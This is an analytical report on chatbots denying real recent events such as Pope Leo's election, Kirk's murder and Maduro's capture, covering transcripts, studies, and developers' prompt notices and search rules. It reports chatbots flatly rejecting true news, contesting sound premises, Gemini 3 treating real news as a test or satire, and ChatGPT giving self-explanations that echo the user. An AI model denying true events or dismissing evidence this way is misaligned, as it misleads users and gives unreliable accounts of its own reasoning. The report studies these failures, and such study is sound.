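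*LiveFact* (2026) tests models on claims using the evidence available at different points before and after an event. It tested eight open-weight models on its December 2025 edition, which has 4,222 claims, 1,404 of them true. It reports that leading models often answer "Ambiguous" or refuse to answer even when the evidence is sufficient to call a claim fake. This excessive caution is the opposite of ChatGPT's error when it called genuine news reports fabricated. But *LiveFact* gives models the evidence and the option to answer "Ambiguous", and a chatbot that skips its web search has neither.

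Models are often cautious when asked simple questions about recent events. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of what models recall about notable events around the world, accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models more often refused to answer. GPT-4o showed the same caution in the test by Pęzik and colleagues. But neither test asked the models to judge whether a reported event was true.

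### Thirty-four denials of Kirk's murder

The roughly 3% figure comes from Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. From September 16 to 18, 2025, about a week after Kirk's murder, they recruited 1,982 American adults. They assigned half to a conversation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the killing. The others read a list of facts or debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

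Among people who believed a conspiracy theory, the conversations about the killing lowered that belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the debate about pets. But in 34 conversations, Gemini claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. About 990 people were assigned to these conversations, so the rate was 3.4% per conversation, not per answer. Each conversation was meant to run for at least five rounds.

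Because the murder came after Gemini's training data ended, the researchers put confirmed facts about it in the instructions and let Gemini search the web to check facts. That is far more help than Gemini would have in an ordinary chat, yet in those 34 cases it denied an event that its own instructions described. This suggests that the rate could be higher for people who ask about a recent killing without supplying any facts.

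The instructions may also have caused some of the denials. Only 7 of the 34 occurred among the 530 people in this group who held a conspiracy theory (1.3%), while the other 27 occurred among the 460 or so who did not (almost 6%). Gemini's task was to argue against conspiracy theories and misinformation, and most of the people without a conspiracy theory had apparently given it nothing to argue against. It may have treated the murder itself as the false belief it was supposed to correct. This is a guess, but it would explain the difference in rates.

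If the guess is right, 3.4% overstates the rate in ordinary use, where nobody has told the chatbot to look for misinformation. The rate may not apply to other companies' products either, since later Gemini models had trouble accepting dates after their training. Costello and colleagues had run a similar experiment in July 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and the shooting at Trump's rally. Their description of its methods mentions no denials, although the model's only information about the shooting came from its instructions. They may not have looked for denials, so the comparison doesn't show that the older model was more reliable.

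## What do the transcripts reveal about the causes?

The main cases differ in what information the chatbot had and in what it took to change its answer. "Unknown" appears often in the table because users rarely recorded the model version or the search setting.

| Event | Chatbot | Training cutoff | Date supplied? | Search run? | What the user showed it | Did it give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
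| Trump rally shooting, July 2024 | Meta AI | About 6 to 16 months earlier, if a Llama 3 model | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing | No, but other users got correct answers |
| US election, November 2024 | gpt-oss-20b | About 5 months earlier | Apparently | Probably not | Corrections | Not reliably |
| Killing of Kirk, September 2025 | Grok | About 10 months earlier, if Grok 4 | Unknown | Unclear | Video, official statements | In some later threads |
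| Killing of Kirk | ChatGPT | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The date of the killing | Yes, after one message |
| Election of Leo XIV, May 2025 | ChatGPT, October 2025 | About 7 or 11 months earlier | Apparently | Not at first | The new pope's name | Yes, in one chat, after a search |
| Election of Leo XIV | ChatGPT, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Two corrections | No |
| The year 2025 | Gemini 3 | Data through 2024 | By the user | Off, then on | Articles, images, Wikipedia entries | Yes, after a search |
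| News of early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Data through 2024 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | Right answer, doubts in the trace |
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | ChatGPT, same day | 15 months earlier | Unknown | Apparently not | Only the question | No follow-up reported |
| Capture of Maduro | ChatGPT, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | News reports, a speech | Partly, the same day |
| Takaichi takes office, October 2025 | ChatGPT, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | Screenshots | After about a month |
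| Mamdani takes office, January 2026 | ChatGPT, April 2026 | Unknown | By the user | No sign of one | His first day in office | Yes, then denied it again |

The range of cutoff dates for Meta AI comes from *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which lists March 2023 for the smaller Llama 3 model and December 2023 for the larger one. It is not known which model, if either, answered the questions about the rally.

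### Missing knowledge

The simplest explanation is that the models had no record of the events. This best fits the case of gpt-oss-20b, which named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 election. OpenAI lists the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024, and it apparently had no search tool, so it had no information about Donald Trump's victory.

Missing knowledge of recent events is enough to produce a stale answer. A model asked for the pope's name gives the last one it has, and nothing in the question suggests that the name is out of date. To deny an event, the model must also treat the user's claim as false. Missing knowledge gives no grounds for doing so, since real events after the cutoff are as absent from the training text as invented ones.

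Models with the same gap in their knowledge also handle it differently. Pęzik and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, both with a stated cutoff of March 2024. On events after their knowledge ran out, the larger version declined to answer 46.1% of the time and the smaller one only 12.6%. If ignorance alone determined the answer, the two should have declined about equally often. But the smaller version was also much worse on events from before the cutoff, so size probably affected more than how often the model declined to answer.

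In one case, ChatGPT had the information it would be expected to lack. It told an EWTN employee Pope Leo's name and election date, then claimed that Francis was alive and had retired to a monastery.

### How sure could ChatGPT have been about the pope?

Even without a search, ChatGPT could have estimated the probability that the pope had changed. The figures below are illustrative, and the death rate is an assumed round number, not one from a life table.

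Suppose that a man of Francis's age has a 15% chance of dying within a year. ChatGPT gave the National Catholic Register's journalist a cutoff of June 2024, which is 16 months, or four-thirds of a year, before October 2025. The chance that Francis survived that long is 0.85 to the power of 4/3, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance that he was no longer pope, and slightly more if he might have resigned.

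Without any information from the user, a model could therefore have named Francis with about an 80% chance of being right. It should have added that he might have died since.

Before the user's correction, the odds that there was a new pope were 1 to 4. Suppose that people are 20 times as likely to tell a chatbot there is a new pope when it's true as when it isn't. The correction then multiplies the odds by 20, to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The name Leo makes little difference, since a truthful user and a joker would both supply a name.

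These assumptions are debatable. If the pope's yearly risk of death is 10% and people are only 5 times likelier to report a new pope when there is one, the probability that there was a new pope drops to about 43%. That would justify asking for a source, but not saying "Pope Leo XIV does not exist." Starting from the 20% estimate, to be 99% sure that there was no new pope, ChatGPT would have needed to assume that users are about 25 times likelier to report a new pope when there isn't one than when there is.

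By the same method, ChatGPT had better grounds for doubting the seizure of Nicolás Maduro. American forces very rarely seize a foreign president. If the chance of it happening to Maduro between the cutoff and January 2026 was 1 in 1,000, a user's statement alone would raise it to only about 2%. Doubt was reasonable, but a flat "That didn't happen" was not, because ChatGPT could have searched.

By late April, the user had also given ChatGPT news reports. Two reports, each 20 times more likely to exist if the capture was real, would raise the probability from 2% to about 89% if they were independent evidence. ChatGPT objected that they weren't, because every document had come from the same person. The objection was reasonable, but ChatGPT could have addressed it by searching for a report the user hadn't supplied, which would have taken seconds.

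### A search that never ran

Wired's test on the day of Maduro's capture is the best evidence of a search failure. Wired used the free, default version of each chatbot a little before 9 am Eastern time, as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched and answered correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The search made the correct answer possible, whatever else had changed in between.

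But running a search doesn't always prevent a denial. When Republic World asked, "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?", ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but treated them as speculative and rejected the premise. Republic World's article is dated January 5, the day of the Tow Center's successful test. It quotes little of the answer, so ChatGPT may have been more cautious than the article implies.

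Gemini 3 Pro's answer about Pete Hegseth is a stronger example. A failure to search can't explain it, because the model's reasoning trace contains the search results and a comment that they looked like satire.

### Assuming that no time has passed

A model may also reason as if it were still the date when its training data ended. Gemini 3's argument with Andrej Karpathy about the year is a clear example. After a search corrected it, Gemini 3 wrote that it was "suffering from a massive case of temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

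ChatGPT's long argument in April about Maduro also fits, although nobody disputed the date. The In That Howling Infinite transcript shows it repeatedly citing the lack of a worldwide reaction, but it could have learned of such a reaction in training only if its training text had continued past January 3.

In the Stanford study, a date in the system prompt often changed what a model said the current year was, but seldom changed the year implied by its verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues traced the two to different stages of training. The stated year depends on the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the model said it was 2223. The implied year comes mostly from the much larger body of text that the model trains on first.

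They also edited the model's parameters directly. One edit changed only the stated year, and another changed only the implied year. But they didn't test whether a model with an outdated implied year is more likely to reject a true report.

The explanation does not fit gpt-oss-20b, which treated the November 2024 election as over and named a winner. It also does not fit Meta AI, which could describe Kamala Harris's campaign but said that a shooting eight days before the campaign began was fictional.

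### Correcting a premise that was true

Developers want chatbots to point out false assumptions, and ChatGPT seems to have treated a true statement as one in its reply to The Irish Times. It offered to correct the columnist "gently but clearly" and said that it couldn't present "false real-world facts as if they were real", which might be a reasonable reply to someone who had fallen for a hoax. Perplexity similarly told Wired that the "premise of your question" had no credible support.

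Four studies from 2026 examine how models handle premises, though none tests reports of recent news. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model given ordinary instructions didn't openly contest any of the false premises in a set of questions. When told to challenge premises, it contested 74% of the false ones, but also 57% of the questions that had nothing wrong with them. In one correction, it wrongly said that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, contested 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions, so the instruction made it object more often but no better at spotting errors.

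Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found the same trade-off across several methods of catching false premises. Many of these methods extract the assumptions in a question and then check each one. The checking step was the weak point because the models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93% of false assumptions about cancer but accepted only 33% of true ones. It accepted 31% of the true ones with web search, and 22% when it reasoned before answering without a search. It did much better on simple encyclopaedic facts, accepting 74% of the true ones without a search and 76% with one.

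Wrongly rejecting true premises matters because most questions rest on them. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and judged that about 13 contained a false premise. If each question had one premise and a chatbot checked them all as accurately as Gemini 3 Flash did, it would rightly reject about 12 false premises. It would also wrongly reject 23 true ones at the rate for encyclopaedic facts, or 58 at the rate for cancer. These figures are also illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for news. The researchers found that answering the question directly gave better results overall than any method that looked for false premises.

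A model that tends to contest premises it can't confirm would be expected to reject an event after its training cutoff unless it ran a search. This explanation is weakened by the fact that models seldom contest premises unless something prompts them to. Anthropic's system prompt told Claude to watch for false presuppositions, but the ChatGPT transcripts don't show ChatGPT's instructions, so we can't tell from them whether it was told to do the same.

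A model could also learn from tests which claims to distrust. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tests whether models correct 300 false premises. One question asks for a comparison of "Gemini 4.5" and "GPT-6.5", which the paper classes as fictional versions. They were fictional when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the question, but either name could belong to a real product within a year or so. Training a model on questions like this would teach it to treat a product it hasn't heard of as made up, although there is no evidence that any developer has used this test for training.

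Models rarely make wrong corrections when they have the evidence in front of them. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. When the user's premise was correct, the models wrongly corrected it only about 1% of the time. A general tendency to contradict people would have shown up in these models too, so it can't explain the denials in the table.

Ruthie Blum's exchange about Charlie Kirk is hard to explain as premise correction. Her first message stated the murder as a fact, and ChatGPT didn't dispute it. That alone isn't surprising, since she had asked for a list, and *Knowing but Not Correcting* found that models are less likely to correct an error inside a routine request. But ChatGPT denied the murder in reply to her next message, which only asked whether the items on the list were real.

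### Suspicion of being tested

The evidence for this cause comes almost entirely from Gemini 3, which repeatedly described real news as part of a test in its traces. The other chatbots blamed hoaxes, satire or the user's confusion. This difference may mean little, because Gemini 3's suspicion appeared in its traces but usually not in its answers, and nobody has published traces for the other chatbots' denials.

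ChatGPT eventually told the writer of In That Howling Infinite, "You were testing whether AI would" cling to its earlier beliefs or update them, but this remark came far too late to explain its first denial. Anyone might have concluded that it was a test after ChatGPT had rejected the BBC report, the Associated Press report and Trump's speech, and the writer had passed on another chatbot's criticism of its overconfidence.

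Meta AI called the shooting fictional and the Harris campaign real in the same answer. This doesn't fit the theory that the model treated the whole conversation as staged, because then nothing would have led it to treat the two events differently.

Suspicion isn't enough to cause a denial either. Gemini 3 Pro treated the news about Hegseth as satire but still gave the user the right answer.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

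A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own messages. Once it has written that an event didn't happen, that claim is part of the text it continues. People in books and articles usually stay consistent from one paragraph to the next, so a model trained on such text will tend to do the same.

In the April conversation, after a long series of rejections, the writer mentioned that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. ChatGPT suggested that this might be "another case of mislabelled or synthetic content, similar to what we've just been dissecting." But the documents about Maduro were genuine, so ChatGPT was using its mistake about them as a reason to doubt a second true claim.

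Even when the chatbot conceded that Maduro was in American custody, it defended its earlier position by saying that "the clean, cinematic version being implied" wasn't settled. The writer had claimed only that American forces had captured Maduro and taken him to New York.

Consistency with earlier replies can't explain a denial in the first reply, such as the one Wired received. It also can't explain why ChatGPT admitted to Abe Gurko that Mamdani was mayor and later denied it again, if both happened in one conversation. Gurko wrote that ChatGPT had always corrected itself before in his two years of using it, so the repeated denials were unusual in his experience.

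In *FPCO-Dialog*, some models corrected false premises at a steady rate over several turns, while others did so less often after the first turn. The controlled evidence therefore doesn't show models growing firmer as a conversation goes on. But those premises concerned pictures and were actually false, whereas the news events were real, so the result may not carry over to arguments about the news. Still, the ChatGPT transcripts in which the model grew firmer may be less typical than they appear, because users whose chatbot concedes at once have less reason to publish the conversation.

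### Can a chatbot explain its own mistake?

Users often asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, and it always gave an explanation. ChatGPT told the National Catholic Register's journalist that it had first relied on its built-in knowledge. Gemini 3 has no internal clock, but it told Karpathy that its internal clock was wrong.

When a chatbot explains why it rejected a user's claim, it generates the explanation the same way as its other answers. It can draw on the conversation and on its training text, which includes a great deal about chatbots' training cutoffs and overconfidence. It has no record of the computations that produced the earlier reply, so it can't look up why it rejected the claim. It can report whether it ran a search if a record of its searches remains in the conversation.

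So the explanation may be correct, as "built-in knowledge" probably was, but it isn't good evidence of the cause, because ChatGPT would probably have said much the same if the cause had been a badly worded system prompt.

The explanations also tend to echo the user's complaint. On May 22, the writer of In That Howling Infinite asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about Mamdani. It replied that it had just demonstrated the writer's point about "when confidence outruns verification". One message later, it said instead that it had "overcorrected" and that the conversation had built up "momentum". Both explanations sound sensible. The second resembles the consistency theory, but the table's support for that theory doesn't depend on ChatGPT's explanation.

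Asking a different chatbot doesn't solve the problem. When the writer consulted Claude, it noted that ChatGPT had accepted Sanae Takaichi as prime minister but not Maduro's capture, and suggested that the difference might depend on how much training data existed about each subject near the cutoff. But ChatGPT had accepted Takaichi only after the writer posted a series of screenshots, so that acceptance is weak evidence about its training data.

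Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative than transcripts. Google DeepMind researchers found a source of Gemini's date confusion by replacing some of its training examples, without questioning the model.

### An inherent limit or a design fault?

Meta described its chatbot's denials of the rally shooting as hallucinations, which it called an industry-wide problem. The Decoder's *Chatbots continue to fail as reliable sources, this time it's Meta's turn* calls hallucinations an inherent feature of the technology and cites Karpathy's view that a hallucination is "just the LLM doing what it always does", which is to generate likely text.

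If the models' tendency to produce likely text were the full explanation, errors should appear in every product and vary from one attempt to the next. The answers gpt-oss-20b gave about the election fit this well, since they included a win for Biden, a win for someone who doesn't exist and a refusal. But in most of the denials of Pope Leo, which came from separate conversations, the chatbots said Francis was still pope. Their tendency to produce likely text can account for that consistency, because Francis was the pope in nearly all the recent text they had learned from. It doesn't explain why one product searches and another doesn't.

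Marcus claims more specifically that language models "lack stable, revisable world models". A person who learns that there is a new pope also concludes that the old one has died or resigned, and still believes both things the next day. If Marcus is right, we would expect a model corrected on one fact to still get related facts wrong and to repeat the original error later.

Several cases are consistent with models lacking a single, revisable idea of the present. Meta AI said that Trump had taken office but still named Biden as president. ChatGPT admitted that it had been wrong about Takaichi, then later the same day denied that Maduro had been captured. The Stanford study offers some controlled support, since editing a model's stated year did not change its implied year, as it would have if both depended on the same idea of the present.

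Marcus's theory doesn't easily explain why Claude and Google's chatbot, which are also built on language models, answered Wired's question correctly that same morning. He suggests that companies quietly fix individual errors by hand. That could be true, but it makes his theory hard to test from outside, because he can attribute any correct answer to a hidden fix.

Columbia Journalism Review called the problem a "product defect", which puts the fault in the design. If that is right, the same model should deny an event under one setup and accept it under another. The evidence for this explanation is stronger. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro changed when it ran a search, and Gemini's date confusion depended on its fine-tuning examples. Instructing a model to challenge premises was enough to make it dispute more than half of a set of sound questions.

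*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* also found that the model's internal activity contained some information about which premises were false that its answers didn't reflect. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to decide which questions the model should challenge. With the probe choosing 35% of the questions, the model contested 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. With the same share chosen at random, it contested 26% and 20%.

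A probe couldn't reveal whether Maduro had been captured, because the model's parameters don't contain that information. At best, it might detect that the subject is unfamiliar and trigger a search. A frozen model's parameters can't include events after its training, and Marcus may be right that such a model will always be bad at reconciling new facts with old ones. Neither limit forces it to deny the event to the user. To measure how much of the problem remains once the design is right, researchers would have to give one model the same true reports many times, switching search and the instructions about false premises on and off separately.

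## How did developers change their products, and did the changes hold?

A developer can't add yesterday's news to a finished model without training it further, so most fixes change the instructions given to the model or make it search more often. Developers have published few of these changes. Willison notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Its archive goes back to July 2024. Outsiders learn about changes at Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and xAI mostly from press statements, notes for programmers and changes in the chatbots' answers.

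### Blocking the subject

A topic block, like the one Meta set up after the shooting at Donald Trump's rally, returns a fixed reply. This works even if the model has no information about the event, so a company can add a block soon afterward.

A block only stops questions it recognises, and a question comparing the shooting with Kamala Harris's campaign seems to have got past Meta's block. PolitiFact's staff got ordinary summaries of the shooting from Meta AI at the end of July, so it could describe the event by then. Those summaries don't show whether the block had prevented any denials before that.

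Perplexity responded more drastically to its bot's errors about Charlie Kirk by taking the bot off X, which ended its accurate posts there as well as its false ones.

By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped refusing to answer news questions, so developers' fixes now have to work while the chatbot is answering.

### Writing the fact into the prompt

Anthropic's prompts contain the clearest examples of fact injection. In October 2025, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Trump had beaten Harris in November 2024 and taken office on January 20, 2025. It instructed the models to mention this only when relevant. Because the prompt includes the fact in every conversation, the answer no longer depends on what the model learned in training or on a search.

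Oddly, both events happened before the end of January 2025, which Anthropic gives as the reliable cutoff for both models. Their training text should therefore have covered the election and, more thinly, the inauguration. Willison's explanation is that the training text also covered Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, and that without the notice the models would deny he was president. This is his interpretation, not Anthropic's statement, but Gemini 3 Pro's answers cast similar doubt on a second Trump term.

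Anthropic dropped the election notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, 2026. Willison connects this with the model's later cutoff, January 2026. If the cutoff was the reason, one about six months into Trump's second term was late enough. In Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the February 17 prompt for Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoff is the beginning of August 2025, has no notice either. Opus 4.6 has a cutoff of the end of May 2025, about four months into the term, and its prompt still included the notice on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026).

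A fact added to a prompt can also go out of date. The election notice calls Trump "the current president" and includes no instruction to check. If Anthropic kept using the notice after he left office, the prompt would give Claude an outdated answer that it would have good reason to accept.

In 2026, Anthropic wrote a more careful notice about its own products. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. On August 9, Willison (2026) quoted the notice from the prompt for Claude Opus 5 and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the episode. The November 9 version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the same text. It states that Claude "knows about them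 only from this notice" and "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Unlike the election notice, it warns that things may have changed and tells Claude to look for newer information when it can search.

Anthropic evidently thought a model might deny a real event even when its prompt contained the facts. It doesn't mention any conversation in which Claude denied the suspension, so the wording may be a precaution.

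Anthropic has to add such a notice to each model's prompt separately, and some prompts lack it. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the newest published prompt for Haiku 4.5 on September 2 was still the one from January 18, which could not have mentioned a suspension in June. The October 23 version includes the notice (Anthropic, *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts*, 2026). The notice is missing from the November 9 prompt for Opus 4.6 and the October 30 prompt for Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*), although both models finished training before June.

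Other companies may inject facts without publishing them. Gary Marcus thought OpenAI had patched ChatGPT's answer about Nicolás Maduro within hours, and Meta reportedly treated its chatbot's confusion about Joe Biden as urgent. Neither company's method is public.

The experiment by Costello and colleagues comes closest to testing fact injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes denied Kirk's murder even though its instructions included the facts. Its task there was to argue against conspiracy theories, and a plain notice without that task might fail less often, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model accepts the fact.

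### Telling the model not to take sides

A behaviour rule can cover events that nobody thought to list. Haiku 4.5's prompt, first published on October 15, 2025, included such a rule for everything after January 2025. Anthropic told the model that it "can't know either way" about these events and should let the user know this. If asked about current officeholders, the model was to give its latest information, warn that things might have changed and suggest turning on web search. Anthropic also told it not to agree with or deny claims about events after January 2025.

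If asked who the pope was, a model that followed the rule would name Francis and warn that the answer might be out of date. If the user then mentioned Leo, it would reply that it couldn't tell whether he was pope. The drawback is that a user who had fallen for a fake headline would get the same reply, so Claude couldn't debunk the hoax without a search.

The rule has had at least three wordings:

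- In October 2025, it covered all claims about later events. Read literally, it would have stopped Claude from confirming Leo's election even after finding it in a search.
- In February 2026, the prompt for Sonnet 4.6 added a reason, which was that Claude can't verify these claims when search is off.
- By September 2026, the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 limited the rule to claims that Claude "can't verify without search", as Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) records.

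The last wording is the best because it lets evidence settle the matter. Anthropic also softened "can't know" to "often can't know", which is more accurate because training text can include some events from after the reliable cutoff.

Fable 5.1's prompt goes further by requiring Claude to say when it can't verify a name, figure or other fact it states, and to admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer. These requirements could also apply to denials, because "no conclave has taken place" is a claim that needs a basis.

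The table compares the instructions each model received in its published prompts. "Neutral" means that Claude should neither accept nor reject a claim about later events. The last column shows whether the prompt mentions the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Prompt version | Reliable cutoff | Later events | Election notice | Suspension notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | End of January 2025 | Neutral, suggest search | Yes | Before the event |
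| Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | End of January 2025 | Search without asking | Yes | Before the event |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | Beginning of August 2025 | Neutral, suggest search | No | Before the event |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | End of January 2026 | Neutral, suggest search | No | Before the event |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | End of June 2026 | Neutral if unverified, suggest search | No | No |
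| Opus 4.7 | October 30, 2026 | End of January 2026 | Neutral if unverified, suggest search | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 | November 9, 2026 | End of May 2025 | Neutral if unverified, suggest search | Yes | No |
| Haiku 4.5 | November 9, 2026 | End of January 2025 | Neutral, suggest search | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 5 | November 9, 2026 | End of May 2026 | Neutral if unverified, suggest search | No | Yes |

Anthropic published these rules without test results. The experiment by Pęzik and colleagues suggests that such a rule could work with some models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always followed an instruction to admit ignorance, but gpt-oss-120b usually didn't.

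A rule may also lose its effect as a conversation gets longer. In its October 2025 prompts, Anthropic warned Claude that it "may forget its instructions over long conversations", and the company can attach a reminder to the user's message. This matters because some of ChatGPT's firmest denials came late in long arguments, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT had a similar rule.

In its newest prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that earlier messages reporting a different knowledge cutoff may be accurate, because users can switch Claude models partway through a conversation. This should keep a model from treating an earlier model's cutoff as a mistake. Switching to a newer model may not undo a denial of a real event, though, because the older model's messages stay in the conversation and the newer model continues from them.

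### Supplying the date

Like most providers, Anthropic puts the date in the system prompt. It also tells Claude to answer as a well-informed person from the month of its cutoff would if they were talking to someone from today. That seems more useful than a bare date, because such a person would know that time had passed and expect to have missed some news. But it could also encourage stale answers, since a well-informed person from January 2025 would name Francis as pope.

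In October 2025, the date came near the start of the prompt. In Fable 5.1's prompt, it appears once, a few lines from the end. Willison thinks this makes sense for caching, which saves money by reusing the work already done on the unchanging part of a prompt. Nobody seems to have checked whether the date's position affects how well Claude keeps track of time.

Google advises programmers who build on Gemini to state the date in their prompts. This only helps if they follow the advice, and a year typed in by hand goes out of date in January. Even a correct date isn't always enough, because Gemini 3 sometimes treated the date in its prompt as part of a fictional scenario.

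The Stanford experiments are the best controlled evidence on this fix. They suggest that a date in the prompt can prevent simple mistakes, such as giving last year as the current year, but may not stop the model from writing as if the date were earlier. Google DeepMind's researchers reduced Gemini's date confusion more directly by replacing training examples, but only in an experiment.

### Searching before answering

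A more reliable fix is to make the chatbot search before it answers certain kinds of question, so that it doesn't have to detect that its information is old. This could greatly reduce the number of denials. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10% of questions about recent events from memory and denies the event in a fifth of those answers, which produces 20 denials per 1,000 questions. If it answered only 1% from memory, it would produce 2, with no change to the model. The example assumes that the chatbot never denies a real event after searching.

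Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to search for current news without asking permission, in the same month that the prompt for Haiku 4.5, which had the same cutoff, told that model to stay neutral. Sonnet 4.5 was to be especially careful to search when asked about "specific binary events", such as deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. These events either happened or didn't, so an answer from memory can be completely wrong. Chatbots have publicly denied the same kinds of event, but Anthropic doesn't cite any incident as the reason for the list.

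Sonnet 4.5's prompt also barred Claude from making "overconfident claims about the validity of search results or lack thereof" and required it to present its findings evenly so that the user could investigate further. The words "or lack thereof" matter because a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing happened. Grok apparently assumed that nothing had happened when it told a user that official sites showed no statement about Kirk's death. The warning about the validity of results would discourage a model from dismissing good results as satire, as Gemini 3 Pro did in its reasoning.

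Neither instruction appears in the later published prompts in the table, which tell Claude to point the user to web search. Removing the instructions would probably be a step backwards, since most people won't search after a confident answer, but the published text may omit the search rules. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about its instructions, it replied that the core prompt was followed by unpublished blocks for particular features, including web search guidelines. Chatbots are unreliable at explaining their mistakes, but the prompt is part of the model's input, so this answer deserves more trust than ChatGPT's explanations of its denials.

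Opus 4.7 may have had a much stronger search rule. An unofficial copy, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), dates the leak to April 22, 2026 and has a block labelled "search_first" near the top. The block requires a search for "EVERY factual question about the present-day world" and states that Claude's confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". One of its examples is a question about who leads a country. A chatbot that followed this rule would search before naming the pope.

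The block is missing from both the April 16 and October 30 versions of the Opus 4.7 prompt that Anthropic published. But a short passage in the leaked copy suggests that the copy is largely genuine. The passage, which begins "Claude defaults to helping", isn't in the published April version but appears word for word in the October 30 one. If the copy's date is right, the leaker had this text six months before Anthropic published it for this model.

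The search block also begins with the statement that Claude has a web search tool, which would be false if the user had switched search off. Anthropic may therefore add the block only when search is on. This fits Fable 5.1's description and would explain why the published and leaked prompts give such different advice. A user's comparison, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, contains the same instruction, so Anthropic may have kept it for a later model.

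Even a strict search rule doesn't cover every case. Several denials began with a task rather than a question. The Irish Times columnist wanted the pope in a photograph, and Abe Gurko wanted an essay edited. Both tasks depended on a current fact, but a rule about factual questions might not trigger a search for either. The user may also have turned search off.

OpenAI's help page sets no comparable rule and leaves ChatGPT to decide when to search. The Tow Center's retest after Maduro's capture shows how much that decision can matter. But searching may not fix every case, since Republic World's test suggests that ChatGPT can find coverage of an event and still reject it.

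### Replacing the model

A newer model's training text can include the disputed events. Opus 4.7's cutoff is the end of January 2026, after the election of Leo, the killing of Kirk, the appointment of Sanae Takaichi and the capture of Maduro. Its information on the capture may be limited, because its training text could include only about four weeks of coverage.

Anthropic has also shortened the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. The gap was about eight and a half months for Haiku 4.5, two and a half for Opus 4.7, and two for Fable 5.1, which was released on September 1, 2026. A shorter gap leaves fewer events that the model might call fabricated, but some gap is unavoidable, and the time since the cutoff keeps growing after release.

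Older models also stay in use. In its November prompts, Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as still available to people who prefer it or want to continue earlier work. By then, more than 17 months had passed since that model's reliable cutoff, and more than 21 months since Haiku 4.5's. As late as September 1, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 as its most recent Haiku model.

A newer model doesn't always reduce the problem, since Gemini 3.1 Pro still doubted later dates.

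### Did the denials come back?

On October 31, 2025, sixteen days after Anthropic published Haiku 4.5's prompt with the neutrality rule, Claude denied to the National Catholic Register's journalist that Leo was pope. The journalist didn't name the model. If it was Haiku 4.5 in one of Anthropic's apps, it broke the rule. If it was Sonnet 4.5, it should have searched, and a search would almost certainly have found the pope. The Claude 4 prompt from May 2025 also told the model to stay neutral. All of these published instructions discouraged a denial, so the model probably failed to follow one of them.

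The journalist could also have used Claude through another company's product. Anthropic's prompts don't apply to its API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own products, so API customers have to supply the date, the neutrality rule, the notices and any instruction to search. Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish its prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work.

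ChatGPT's denials recurred over several months. In October 2025 it withdrew its denial of Leo after searching online, but the correction applied only to that conversation, and a column published in February 2026 included another denial. It also denied Maduro's capture on January 3, described it correctly on January 5, and denied it at length in late April, after a user mentioned it only in passing. OpenAI may never have patched the answer. If it did so in January, the patch had either stopped working by April or didn't cover a mention like that one.

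Perplexity said its bot made errors about Kirk because it lacked the company's latest improvements. Less than four months later, Perplexity's main chatbot denied Maduro's capture, so the improvements evidently didn't rule out the same kind of error.

xAI didn't explain Grok's errors about Kirk. Correct replies appeared by the next morning, but they may only reflect the growing number of news reports rather than a change by xAI.

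### The models of late 2026

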